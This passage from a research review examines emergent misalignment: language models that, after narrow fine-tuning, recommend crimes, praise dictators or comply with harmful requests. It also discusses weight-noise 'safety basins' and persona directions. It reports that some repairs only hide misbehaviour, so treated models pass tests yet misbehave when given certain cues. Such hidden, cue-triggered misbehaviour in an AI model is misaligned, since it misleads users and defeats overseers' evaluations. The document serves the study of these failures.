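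The analogy is weaker in other respects. People can look at a slightly altered image of a panda and agree that it still shows a panda, which gives them an independent standard for calling the change small. Two goals only 0.1 apart, however, may differ in a single decisive outcome. The experimenters could also calculate how each small change to an image would affect the classifier's answer, whereas nobody can yet calculate how small changes to a goal would affect its acceptability. Finally, altering an image leaves the classifier unchanged, while altering an AI's goal usually means changing the network's weights.

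## Trained language models: how short is the step between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour?

The nearest thing to direct evidence about AI goals comes from language models whose behaviour changes broadly after a little extra training. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. We can treat these weights as the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions and ask how far the point has to move before the model often gives unacceptable answers.

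### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to recommend crimes and praise dictators when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

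The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48. Even on the eight selected questions, most answers were acceptable.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also got it with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score that was higher for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

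The change to the weights can be very simple. As Wang and colleagues report, Edward Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a model with 14 billion weights, they reached 40 per cent misaligned answers while 99 per cent of answers stayed coherent. They also produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them, and its rank limits how complicated the correction can be. A rank-1 correction to a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns can be specified with 10,240 numbers, although it can alter all 26 million entries (derived here).

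A low-rank change can still be a long one, because multiplying a rank-1 correction by 1,000 leaves its rank at 1. The expansion theorem is about distance, so low rank alone doesn't show that misaligned models are close by.

Later experiments confirm that the content of the training data matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 17 and 35 per cent across several models and subjects, while fine-tuning on aligned answers rarely caused misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with rank-32 adapters and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so that rate alone doesn't show where a model lies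 relative to a single boundary between good and bad behaviour.

Misaligned answers also don't establish that a model has a misaligned goal. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity they call the "toxic persona". It is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. A model that answers like a villain a fifth of the time may not be pursuing any goal across conversations. To find out whether it has a bad goal, one would have to test whether it works towards the same end over long tasks and in varied circumstances.

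### The way back

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. On a wider range of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly more common after 180 training steps than in the original model. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

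Returning a misaligned model to acceptable behaviour may take more training than it first appears. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied one model and mainly one subject, so this doesn't prove that answer length explains the GPT-4o result, but that experiment should be repeated with matched lengths.

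Some repairs hide the misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Nadaf tried to edit misalignment out of a model's weights after training. The edited model became misaligned again under the same small internal push as the unedited one, so the edit had not moved it any farther from misalignment.

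### Gradual or abrupt?

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, when the direction of the adapter's correction suddenly rotated. Rao and colleagues saw a similar spike around step 200 of their first training phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers or recur in later phases.

Part of the apparent abruptness comes from how researchers count misaligned answers. In the usual test, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30. A model's answers can get steadily worse for some time before many of them score that low. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona was already more active with 5 per cent bad data, while the measured misalignment was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent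 bad data.

Nadaf used a more sensitive measure, which compares the probabilities the model gives to a misaligned answer and an aligned answer to the same question. The first training step already shifted this measure, and the size of the shift on each question predicted how far the measure would move on that question over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of almost 0.8. Yet after those steps, the judge's ratings did not distinguish models trained on insecure code from models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The measure can shift without changing the verdict, as a smooth score on the sphere can.

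### Random changes to the weights

Fine-tuning pushes a model in particular directions. To learn about its surroundings in general, researchers add random noise to the weights.

In 2024 Peng, Chen and colleagues, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this to four open models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Within a certain distance of the original weights, the models kept refusing. Beyond it, their refusals dropped almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". The models' knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and history declined gradually. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved a model out of the basin, but adding an equal number of safe examples kept it inside.

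The average over three random directions was already close to the average over eight. We would expect this of any sufficiently smooth score because of Lévy's lemma (derived here), but the agreement doesn't prove that the lemma is the reason.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found a more gradual change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights:

| Noise level | Harmful compliance, by one classifier | Harmful compliance, by another | Perplexity |
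|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 20.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so the noise was damaging the model's general abilities too. The two studies scale their noise differently, so all of Liu's levels may be smaller than the distance at which Peng's models failed. In that case, the results are compatible.

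Neither study measured emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues found that a standard test of harmful requests hardly detected it, because emergently misaligned models mostly give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) examined refusals by copying parts of a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. Some parts restored far more refusals than others, but copying additional parts sometimes reduced refusals. So a model doesn't necessarily become safer at every step as its weights move from unsafe to safe.

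Random noise can also improve a model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights. The share of random changes that improved performance on a given task was negligible in small models and grew steadily with size. Most of the improved copies were specialists that did better on one task and worse on others. Gan and Isola call these experts around a large model a "thicket". They roughly matched standard training methods by choosing the best 50 of 5,000 perturbed copies and letting them vote on each answer.

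But the success of this method is weak evidence for a thicket. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others. They then selected the best copies and took a vote, as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent when they perturbed the weights of the same number of copies. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from varied answers, selection and voting. This result does not undermine the direct counts of improved copies, but some of the improvement is superficial. In one of Gan and Isola's tests, correcting the format of answers contributed more than correcting the reasoning.

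### Many dimensions, or a few important directions?

If acceptable models mostly lay close to the edge of their set, as acceptable goals do on the sphere, we would expect short steps to lead into misalignment and back. A simpler explanation is that training produces a few internal directions that control broad behaviour, so a small change along one of them affects many behaviours at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, provide evidence for such directions in harmless behaviours. At each layer, they added one vector to the model's internal activity, using the same vector for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, as much as a rank-8 adapter with about 200 times as many parameters.

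They then altered vectors trained to produce nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona. Typically, a vector kept at least 90 per cent of its effect when they shortened it to 80 per cent of its length or rotated it by up to 34 degrees. It kept half when they shortened it to 61 per cent or rotated it by 50 degrees. A vector rotated by 34 degrees still reaches 83 per cent as far in its original direction, and one rotated by 50 degrees reaches 64 per cent as far, so the rotation results nearly match the shortening results. The effect therefore seems to depend almost entirely on how far the vector reaches in that direction (derived here). An exception is a rotation towards the vector for a competing behaviour, which weakens the effect more.

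Gröger and colleagues use the width of these regions to explain the thickets. In the models where random search worked at all, it found improved copies for 17 per cent of the cases with the widest regions and for none of those with the narrowest.

Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model come closest to a test for misalignment. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when it read identical answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The differences in four unrelated subjects largely shared a few directions out of 5,120. Nadaf then blocked these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice, or added them to the original model:

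| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the shared directions blocked | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions blocked | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared directions added strongly | 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, a random direction added just as strongly | None |

With weaker pushes along the shared directions, the rate rose gradually, from 0.3 to 5.6 to 19.8 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found signs that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

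Blocking the directions in the model's internal activity also stopped it from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the block may have prevented broad misalignment by preventing that narrow learning. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6 per cent misaligned answers against 26.7). Many different weight changes may lead to the same internal shift, so a shift that involves only a few directions in activity need not involve only a few in weight space.

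Nadaf's result counts against the idea that misaligned models are scattered in every direction, because if they were, blocking a few directions would leave plenty of other routes to them. It doesn't count against the expansion theorem, since the theorem's worst case, a set with a flat edge, also has just one direction that leads straight to it.

A better test would count how many randomly perturbed copies of a well-behaved model are broadly misaligned but still coherent. The theorem can explain short steps only if such copies make up a large enough share. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 moves a model with 7 billion weights a distance of about 418. If 1 copy in 1,000 were misaligned, then by the Gaussian version of the theorem at least half of all copies would be within 0.016 of a misaligned one, regardless of any special directions created by training. But if most copies needed a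 carefully aimed step of length 1 or more to become misaligned, which is still tiny compared with 418, misaligned copies could make up no more than 1 in 10^8,000 of the total (derived here). High dimension would then not explain the short step, and a few directions in which behaviour changes steeply would be the better explanation.

The count would describe random noise around one trained model, but further training doesn't move a model at random. Nadaf measured the cosine between a training step and the direction in weight space that most favours misaligned answers. It was about 0.019 for the first step on insecure code and 0.000003 for a random direction. It was 0.023 for ordinary chat data, so a high cosine doesn't show that the data is harmful, but steps based on real text have cosines thousands of times larger than random ones. We also can't infer how far apart two models' goals are,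 if they have any, from the distance between their weights. Two very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and a short step along a sensitive direction can change it completely.
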